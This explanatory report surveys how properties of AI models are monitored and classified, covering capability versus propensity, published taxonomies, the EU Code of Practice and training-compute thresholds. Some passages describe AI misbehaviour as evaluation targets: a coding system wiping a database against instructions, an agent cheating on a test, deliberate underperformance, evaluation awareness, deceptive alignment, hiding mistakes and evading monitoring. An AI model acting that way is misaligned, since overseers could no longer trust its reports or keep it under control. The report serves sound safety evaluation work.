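# Which properties of AI models to monitor, and how they are sorted for evaluation

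## What it means to monitor a property of an AI model

Monitoring a property of an AI model means measuring it repeatedly to judge how much risk the model poses. The property can concern the model itself (such as its skill at hacking), how its developer made it, or how people use it. Companies that build the most advanced models, government institutes and independent testers all do this monitoring. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Some monitoring has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and providers of such models have extra duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, which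 includes a *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out one way to meet those duties.

People in the field disagree about what to monitor. Some would measure the computation that went into a model, others would measure its general ability, and others would test for particular dangerous skills, the power to persuade or bad behavioural tendencies. Others would monitor who has access to the model and what they do with it. Researchers have published several schemes for sorting these options. Some of the disagreement arises because developers can measure some things long before a model is finished and others only once people are using it.

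### When a measurement is possible

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which are called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. For text, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or that are correct in mathematics or code. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, and deploy the result to customers or only to their own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*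 describes these stages and adds that they overlap in practice, since developers keep adjusting a system after release.

Before training starts there is no model to test, but the developer knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, and can estimate the training compute from that. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation.

During pretraining, the developer can track the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that proposes comparing developers by this measure, describes it as the company's primary way of tracking progress over the years. Developers can measure the loss before anyone has worked to draw particular skills out of the model, but it is a vague guide to what the model will be able to do. According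 to the essay, it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular levels of loss.

Developers can also test unfinished versions of a model. The Code calls for light, often automated tests at "trigger points" during development, which a provider may set by elapsed time, training compute or a change in who has access. Developers also need to monitor behaviour during reinforcement learning. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

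Signatories of the Code must complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. At this point evaluators can give the finished model questions and practical tasks, attack its safeguards, and run uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model.

After release, evidence also comes from usage logs, user complaints, incident reports and posts on public forums. This evidence matters because results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Use can begin well before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures in a long-running model that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures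 and began to monitor the model's whole course of action on a task. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, it would have mostly lost the ability to pause access and monitor use, because people can run such models outside any monitored environment and nobody can recall the copies.

### The basic terms, applied to a coding agent

Suppose a company builds a coding agent, a model connected to software that lets it plan tasks, run programs and edit files. The agent turns out to be good at finding security flaws.

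That skill is a capability, meaning something a model can do when it is set up and prompted to do its best. It is also a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, although the owner of a program needs the same skill to repair it. Real agents have it to a considerable degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. To bring out an agent's best performance, evaluators have to try different prompts, supply tools, let the agent make many attempts and keep the best one, and perhaps train it further on similar tasks. This is called elicitation. Without enough of it, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the agent's limits.

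Now suppose the agent is fixing a customer's website and finds a flaw in the payment system. It might report the flaw, ignore it, or exploit it to finish the job sooner. Its propensity is what it tends to do under ordinary conditions. Tests of propensity often have no right answer, so they record which option the model chooses. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes an item for risk aversion that offers the model $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average the three options pay $10, $15 and $5, so a consistent preference for the first or the last indicates an attitude to risk. The paper tests four such traits and reports that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways. The traits were mild (another was a preference for red over blue), so the result supports the idea that propensities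 can be measured but doesn't show that a tendency to exploit flaws can be.

Capability and propensity are easy to confuse. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of truthfulness, which requires both knowing the facts and being willing to state them. A model whose answers become more truthful may have become more honest, or it may know more. Similarly, a coding agent that never exploits a flaw may be restrained, or it may be bad at finding flaws. Propensity can also obscure capability. Grey and Segerie cite a test of AI research skills in which an agent cheated instead of solving the task, so the test didn't show whether it had the skill.

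Internet access is an affordance, meaning a tool, connection or resource that lets a model act on the world. Our agent can find flaws without harming anyone while it is sealed inside a test machine, but it could do great harm with a network connection and an administrator's password. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) mentions a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This required both a propensity to override instructions and write access to the database. Definitions of the term vary. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, treats an agent's components and design as affordances and counts executing code among its capabilities. Under the definitions used here, skill at writing code is a capability and permission to run it is an affordance.

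Evaluators can often find an affordance in a list of permissions. They cannot observe capabilities and propensities directly, so they need an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property. An indicator of the agent's skill might be the share of 200 planted flaws that it finds. An indicator of its propensity to exploit flaws without permission might be the share of simulated jobs in which it does so.

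A threshold is a value at which a stated duty or safeguard applies. The company might decide that if the agent finds more than half of the planted flaws, only vetted security firms will get access. The 10^25 figure in the AI Act is a threshold on training compute. For thresholds that companies set themselves, the *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for measurable tiers that refer to capabilities, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. It also calls for a safety margin, partly because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

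The agent causes serious harm only if several of these conditions hold together. A threat model describes how they combine: the agent finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it, reaches the target over a network and does the damage. The bad intention can also come from a criminal who is giving the agent orders. A well-behaved agent then protects the target only as long as the criminal cannot remove its safeguards or persuade it to help.

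### How much one reading should change a judgement

Evidential value is how much a reading should change one's estimate of a risk. Suppose evaluators, going by earlier models, put the chance that a new coding agent can break into well-defended systems at 5%. Their test flags 90% of models with this capability and 10% of models without it. If the test flags the agent, their estimate should rise from 5% to about 32%.

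A flag is weaker evidence of the capability than the 90% suggests. Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have the capability. The test would flag 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, would be capable. If the test doesn't flag the agent, it is one of 860 such models, of which only 5, or about 0.6%, are capable. The table compares these figures with those for a test that misses half of the capable models but is otherwise the same.

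| Out of 1,000 models, 50 of them capable | Test that catches 90% | Test that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Capable, missed | 5 | 25 |
| Not capable, flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Not capable, cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of the capability after a flag | 32% | 21% |
| Chance of the capability after a clear result | 0.6% | 2.8% |

The worse test still gives a useful alarm, since a flag raises the chance that the model has the capability from 5% to 21%, but a clear result is much less reassuring than one from the good test. Before testing, the odds that the model has the capability are 1 to 19. A flag from the good test multiplies those odds by nine, because a capable model is nine times as likely as another to be flagged (90% against 10%), and a clear result divides them by nine. With the worse test, a flag multiplies the odds by five, but a clear result divides them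 by only 1.8.

A high miss rate is a realistic worry. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) name inadequate elicitation as a cause of false negatives and note that a model might also underperform on purpose. Grey and Segerie point out that a test can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds this asymmetry into its mathematical model of testing, which treats the highest level of danger found in a set of tests as a lower bound on how dangerous the system is.

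False alarms are a problem when the target is rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper about screening populations for a small number of targets, shows that a flag becomes less reliable once the expected false flags are about as numerous as the true ones. The example above is past that point, with 95 false flags to 45 true ones. Evaluators could require stronger evidence before raising a flag, but they would then miss more of the real targets, so the gain may be smaller than hoped.

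A second test helps more if its errors are independent of the first test's. If an equally good test of this kind also flags the agent, the chance that the agent has the capability rises from 32% to 81%. If both tests rely on the same weak prompting, or the agent hides its skill from both, the second result adds little information. These figures also assume that the error rates are known. To measure how often a test misses capable models, evaluators need capable models to try it on, and for a new capability there may not be any yet.

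### Four questions for any monitored property

Error rates are rarely available, so it helps to ask rougher questions about a property: how early someone can measure it, how closely it tracks the harm, how easily someone can game it, and whether an outsider can check it.

Measuring a property early leaves time to act. For some models, the time before release matters most, because someone could steal the weights or the model could do damage inside the company. One approach is to test for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if the dangerous skill requires the precursor, and only if there is enough training between the two to run a test. They know of no method for predicting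 how large that gap will be, or whether there will be one.

Researchers call an indicator's closeness to the harm its validity. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from an international conference, define validity as how well a tool measures what it is meant to measure. Barnett and Thiergart add that a failed test can support an argument for safety only if success on the test task is necessary for success at the harmful one. Our agent might miss every planted flaw and still get into a company's network by tricking an employee out of a password, so its poor score would not show that it was safe. Validity also depends on which harm is meant. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the EU's Code counts it as loss of control when people can no longer "reliably direct" a model, whereas the International AI Safety Report requires that they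 have no clear path back to control. An incident like the wiped database meets the Code's definition but falls well short of the report's. An indicator could therefore track one of these harms closely and be nearly useless for the other.

Either the developer or the model can game a measurement. Test questions end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and scores rise without a matching gain in skill. Song and colleagues recommend keeping test materials secure for this reason. Models also find loopholes in tests, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness. A model can't game a count of its training compute, but the developer could, because the developer does the counting.

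Who can check a property depends on who has the necessary access. Anyone with access to a public model can repeat a published test on it. Outsiders can learn little from a pretraining loss without the text on which the developer computed it, and only the developer has the usage logs. Outsiders can see least of all about systems that companies run only internally. The *Safety & Security Chapter* partly addresses these limits on outside access for models on the European market, but exempts those no riskier than an established safe model. Signatories are to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its written reasoning where that exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to this last version matters because an evaluator who sees only the public version may record a refusal when the model could have done the task without its safeguards.

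## The published schemes for sorting monitored properties

Evaluators have no agreed list of properties to monitor. Several published schemes sort the properties differently because they were written for different purposes. A scheme for catching models that could kill thousands of people can leave out many properties that a scheme for complying with EU law has to include.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

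Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up a list from which later schemes still borrow. The authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, wanted tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The results would inform decisions about whether to go on training a model, whether to release it and how well to guard it. They proposed testing for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply capabilities harmfully, which they call alignment. Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries:

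- cyber-offence: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and avoiding detection afterwards
- deception: making people believe falsehoods and keeping the story consistent
- persuasion and manipulation: changing what people believe, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't
- political strategy: planning how someone could gain influence in a setting with many rivals
- weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones
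- long-horizon planning: making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong
- AI development: building new AI systems or improving existing ones
- situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, under test or in use
- self-proliferation: escaping its environment, earning money and buying computing power to run more AI systems

Most of these skills would help someone attack or influence other people. Situational awareness is on the list because it would help a misaligned model evade oversight. The list leaves out skills that are useful for almost anything, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although its authors acknowledged that these could contribute to the same harms. Leaving them out keeps the list short, and a test for browsing would flag nearly every current model anyway. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for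 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that evaluations still neglect how worrying capabilities depend on benign ones like running code and searching the web. Testing each property in isolation could make the risk look either smaller or larger than it is.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest that alignment tests check whether a model pursues long-term goals of its own, seeks power, resists shutdown, colludes with other AI systems, and refuses users who want its dangerous capabilities. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned, so good results on the alignment tests do not change that classification. Alignment results matter afterwards, when the developer decides whether it has enough assurance to release the model. This order suits anyone who trusts capability tests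 more than alignment tests, since a model that behaves well under test may be deceiving its testers.

Grey and Segerie keep the division between capability and propensity and add a third property, control, which is whether safety measures hold when the model tries to get around them. To test control, evaluators should elicit the model's best capabilities and worst propensities at the same time. A good result may mean that the monitoring caught every attempt, or that the model wasn't capable enough to make a serious one. In the second case, the same safety measures may fail against a more capable model.

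Grey and Segerie's review, written as a textbook chapter, sorts whole evaluations by the property they measure, the technique they use, and the framework that turns the result into a decision. Techniques are behavioural if evaluators study a model's outputs and internal if they examine the workings of the network. The frameworks are companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's, which defines a series of safety levels with tests and safeguards that are stricter at each level. For the coding agent in the previous section, the property would be skill at finding flaws, the technique a behavioural test with planted flaws, and the framework the company's rule about who gets access. Separating the three helps when two evaluations disagree, because they may have measured the same property with different techniques.

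Other writers go into more detail about method. Riché, JaimeRV and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy Of AI System Evaluations*, list 24 dimensions on which evaluations can vary, including who analyses the results and whether a test would still work after its questions leaked. They describe the list as unfinished and say they are not especially satisfied with it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) classifies capability tests by five features, including whether the test uses live services and whether people may help the agent past incidental obstacles. Features like these describe how a test works but do not determine which properties to test.

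### The people around the model

Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend mainly on social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) includes those risks. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel worked on both papers in the same year, so the difference probably has more to do with the papers' purposes than with any disagreement. Weidinger and colleagues wanted a framework for the whole range of harms from generative AI, from stereotyped images to effects on employment. They took from safety engineering the idea that checking each component separately cannot show that a complex system is safe.

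Their framework has three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system and its parts. At the human interaction layer, they study the people who use it, and at the systemic impact layer, they study society, the economy and the natural environment. Misinformation, for example, needs evaluation at all three layers. Evaluators can measure how often a model produces false statements, but they also have to study readers, because whether readers believe those statements depends on things like clear labels on AI-generated text. Whether the falsehoods then damage trust in the news depends partly on fact-checkers and other institutions. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time.

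In this framework, "capability" covers a model's training data, its filters, its energy use and how often it reproduces harmful stereotypes. Grey and Segerie would call the last of these a propensity. The claim that capability evaluations dominate the field therefore means different things under the two definitions.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety evaluations known to them up to October 2023 and found that most belonged to the capability layer, as they define it. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and they found none for video. The count is three years old, and they did not claim that it was complete, but it shows why their scheme is useful. An evaluator who sorts only by dangerous capability would not notice that the other two layers were nearly empty.

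### The EU's lists

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four risks: loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Cyber offence means large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

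A separate appendix lists sources of risk, meaning factors that could cause a risk alone or in combination. Its three explicitly non-exhaustive lists cover 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other" sources. The capabilities include most of those Shevlane and colleagues listed, and also the kind of general skills they left out, such as learning new tasks, using tools, and handling images and sound. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, hallucination, discriminatory bias and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have.

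The third list includes access to tools, the release strategy, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders. Only some of these are affordances in the sense used here. A large number of users, for example, doesn't let a model do anything new, but it means a fault reaches more people.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this means providers must examine sources of risk other than capabilities, such as a tendency to hallucinate. Suppose a company's model is popular as a companion. The company starts with five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives public mental health as one example, so the company lists emotional dependence as a possible risk. It also considers research,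 incidents involving its own and similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the EU body that receives its reports.

The company then considers the nature of the risk. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Six other features count, including whether the risk grows with the model's reach and whether the damage is hard to reverse. The company also considers the sources of the risk, which here are probably the ability to persuade, a tendency to use that ability harmfully and the number of users. If it concludes that the risk is systemic, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

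The company might argue that emotional dependence is not specific to the most advanced models, since people also grow attached to much simpler chatbots. If that argument succeeded, the risk would probably drop out of the process even if it affected many people. Signatories have to assess the four named risks, however, whatever the outcome of the process.

### Six properties in four schemes

The table shows where six properties belong. Where a scheme has no category for a property, it gives the nearest thing.

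| Property | Shevlane and colleagues | Grey and Segerie | Weidinger and colleagues | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No category | No category | No category; energy use is in the capability layer | Training compute can trigger tests; computing power available to the model is an affordance |
| Cyber ability | Dangerous capability | Dangerous capability | Capability layer | Capability; cyber offence is also a named risk |
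| Persuasion | Dangerous capability | Dangerous capability | Human interaction layer | Capability; harmful manipulation is also a named risk |
| Deception | Dangerous capability | Capability and propensity | False output in the capability layer; misled people in the interaction layer | Capability and propensity |
| Internet access | Browsing left out as generally useful | Affordance, which evaluators vary during tests | No category | Access is an affordance; skill with tools is a capability |
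| Number of users | Part of the decision about deployment | No category | Systemic impact layer, through take-up and effects of scale | Among "other" sources of risk |

The schemes agree most closely on cyber ability. They differ on persuasion because Weidinger and colleagues treat it as an interaction between a model and a person, which a test without human participants would miss. An evaluator following Shevlane and colleagues could start with the model's persuasive skill and might accept a simulated audience.

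The published schemes barely include compute, perhaps because it doesn't harm anyone by itself. The AI Act uses training compute to presume systemic risk, but the Code's drafters note, in a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, that the Act's definition centers on capabilities.

### Deception as a skill and as a habit

Shevlane and colleagues class deception as a capability, meaning skills such as inventing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect the listener and keeping track of what to withhold. Grey and Segerie also list it as a propensity to mislead on purpose. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking, reproduces a 2025 list that puts "deception" under capabilities and "deceptive alignment" under propensities. Deceptive alignment roughly means that a model pretends to share its developer's goals.

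The category determines the test. To measure the skill, an evaluator tells the model to lie, gives it good prompts and several attempts, and counts how many listeners it fools. The evaluator must measure the habit without asking for a lie, so they give the model an ordinary job in which lying would help it, such as reporting on work it has botched, and count how often it conceals the truth.

Suppose a model fools 60 of 100 listeners when told to, but hides its mistakes in only 2 of 500 ordinary jobs. If the worry is that a fraudster will use the model, the 60% matters and the 0.4% hardly does, because the fraudster will ask it to lie. But if the model does a million ordinary jobs with little supervision, it would hide mistakes in about 4,000 of them. A developer might deal with the fraudster by restricting access, but would need to retrain the model or check its work to deal with the hidden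 mistakes.

A model's skill at lying also affects how far anyone can trust a measurement of how often it lies. A good liar that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, so a low rate of observed lying is more reassuring if the model is a poor liar. The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation of propensities as well as capabilities, but harder testing helps only up to a point. For a propensity, it reveals the worst behaviour that testers can provoke, which may be far from what ordinary users see.

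*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the boundary harder to draw because it lists deception as a dangerous capability but defines it as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. To establish deception in this sense, evaluators would need some evidence of what the model internally represented as true. Counting the listeners it misled would not be enough, since the model might simply have been wrong.

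Deception is one of several properties that are classified inconsistently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also puts power-seeking under dangerous capabilities, although the same two authors call it a propensity in *Safety by Measurement*. Shevlane and colleagues count resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, whereas the Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails with affordances and other sources. An evaluator who treats this resistance as a propensity may send the model harmful requests and count its refusals. One who treats a lack of it as a vulnerability is more likely to hire skilled attackers and see how long the guardrails last. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

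### Kind of property, domain of harm and stage of life

Lists of things to monitor often mix three ways of sorting. Capability, propensity and affordance are kinds of property. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and damage to public health are domains of harm. Training, testing before release and use by customers are stages in a model's life. Each measurement can be sorted in all three ways. For example, a test of the coding agent's skill at finding flaws measures a capability, concerns cyberattacks and takes place before release. A log of customers' attempts to attack other people's systems with the agent also concerns cyberattacks, but it records use, so it can't be collected until the agent has customers.

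The Code largely separates domains from kinds of property by listing the four risks separately from their sources. But its list of capabilities includes offensive cyber skills and weapons alongside long-term planning and tool use, which could contribute to almost any harm. A team that works down this list might test planning and cyber skill individually and never find out whether the model can plan a cyberattack. *PRA for AI Framework*, a method for assessing how an AI system could cause harm, separates domains from kinds of property more strictly. It keeps capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances apart from the areas where harm occurs, and assessors trace the paths between them in both directions.

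Sorting by domain can show what people overlook. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) applied two lists of harm domains, one by Weidinger and colleagues, to three collections: risks developers described for their own models, risks from academic research, and reports of real incidents. The developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias and model limitations, while the researchers emphasised governance and society. Both groups gave too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. However, the incident database relies on media reports, which probably cover sudden harms to identifiable people more than slow changes in society, so the researchers' emphasis may be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

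The domains in the study also overlapped. A language model sorted the academic risks into seven domains, and its labels matched the human labels 83% of the time. The study found that many of the mismatches were not clearly errors, because one risk can belong to several domains. For example, false AI-generated content that also spreads discrimination fits under both misinformation and discrimination.

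In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort by stage first, considering only systems already in use. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws on 87 papers and three workshops, and groups monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Some of these barely figure in a scheme for extreme risks. For example, functionality monitoring checks whether a system continues to work as intended, while Shevlane and colleagues exclude failures that come from incompetence. The report describes best practices for monitoring after release as still at an early stage. It also leaves out measures of how widely people have adopted AI, so the number of users has no obvious place in its scheme.

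### Taxonomies from 2026

The older schemes covered propensities less well than capabilities. The Code lists tendencies as different as discriminatory bias and collusion but provides no common scale for them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the Code as one reason to measure propensities. It covers 28 of them, each with a scoring guide from −3 to +3, and sorts them into survival (such as aversion to risk), needs (such as the need for power), personality, influence (such as altruism and narcissism) and values (such as tradition).

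The battery gives evaluators definitions from psychology and a scale for comparing traits, but it matches the Code only loosely. Its entry for the need for power resembles the Code's "power-seeking", but it has no entry for lawlessness or resistance to changes in a model's goals. It also treats wanting power and valuing it as separate traits because psychologists do, though the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that this distinction holds for AI.

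Their check on the test questions was fairly modest. One language model wrote each question to pick out a particular range of a trait, and another judged the range without seeing the intended one. Across 8,374 questions, the two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The check did not estimate any system's propensities.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) focuses more on how properties combine. It divides the risk of losing control into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. Evasion would count as a capability under the Code, but scoring it separately can help developers choose a response. They could address a bad motive with more training and skilled evasion with better monitoring, and a single score would not show which was needed. In the study, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5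 had similar overall scores but very different mixtures of the three factors. All the systems tested scored low, between 0.06 and 0.17, so it is hard to know whether the three factors would work as well for a dangerous system.

Shared categories do not make results comparable by themselves, because two developers can both report on "cyber-offence" after setting their models quite different tasks. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, still counts Shevlane and colleagues among its closest predecessors, but objects that existing tests each belong to one company, cover one capability or produce separate results that nobody can combine into one profile.

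*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) also calls for a set of measures, each with a stated role, but advises against averaging them into one score. It classifies compute more clearly than the older schemes do, treating training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of data as inputs that do not count as capability by themselves. Monitors therefore need separate evidence of how well training FLOP predicts what a model can do. For the compute a model uses while it works, the paper recommends measuring how performance changes with more attempts, tokens or tools, because a score at one fixed budget can understate a system's performance or rank systems in the wrong order.

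## Monitoring compute and other resources

Training compute is one of the first things anyone can know about a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for monitoring it in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They think it should be used only to identify which models need closer inspection, with safeguards then chosen based on other evidence.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a reasonable estimate:

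C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

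Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model of the same size would cross the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those, N should be that smaller number.

The formula can also estimate the number of training tokens from compute and parameter count. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, reports an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B. Given the model's 405 billion parameters, this estimate implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

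Someone who knows neither number can estimate compute from the hardware instead. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can execute about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The planned model would need roughly 4,800 of these chips for ten weeks at full speed, and more in practice, because chips spend some time waiting for data. A cloud company renting out the chips could make this estimate from its own records without seeing the model's design or training text.

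### A crude measure that is available early

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute generally lowers the pretraining loss, and a lower loss usually goes with greater capabilities. Greater capabilities tend to raise risk, because the model is more useful to criminals and more people come to depend on it. None of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

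Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter because better measures arrive later, cost more or are easier to game. A developer who knows that a training run will be large can tighten security before there are any weights to steal, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model. Compute is harder to game because cutting it makes a model weaker, at least while training methods stay the same, but a developer could design a model to do badly on a capability test without making it less capable. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, so a high threshold would exempt most universities and small companies.

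Other laws already use easy measurements in this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks it creates. Regulators can use the number of users to decide where to look first, though it doesn't establish that a platform is harmful. Similarly, a model that crosses a compute threshold would then undergo capability tests and a risk assessment, and its developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

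When compute is used to select models for testing, missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. A false alarm only leads to an extra round of testing, while a missed model may never be tested. The case for using compute therefore depends on dangerous capabilities appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that this is likely because the most advanced language models had consistently used the most compute.

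### The legal thresholds and what changed in 2026

A provider whose model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose under the EU AI Act.

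The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text, images and sound
- the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 businesses there have registered to use it
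- the number of registered end users

An efficient model with many users could therefore count as a systemic risk even if it was trained with modest compute. But the Commission has to make that judgement itself, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A 2023 US executive order also used a threshold of 10^26, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

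The EU's July 2026 amendments to its AI Act postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission can revise the Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models without new legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, was among the experts who supported a revision along with a way for providers to contest the result. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed itself, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of laws with compute thresholds, still gives the EU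 threshold as 10^25. It also found that no existing threshold regime bases duties on the compute a model uses after training.

### A fixed line and improving methods

Researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The table shows how much compute it would take to reproduce a result that first took 10^25 FLOP, at that rate and at twice that rate.

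| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of performance has kept falling threefold each year, a developer could now match a model that was at the threshold in 2023 with less than a twentieth of the compute.

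At the same time, large training runs are becoming more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more models overall and still miss more models with the abilities that originally caused concern.

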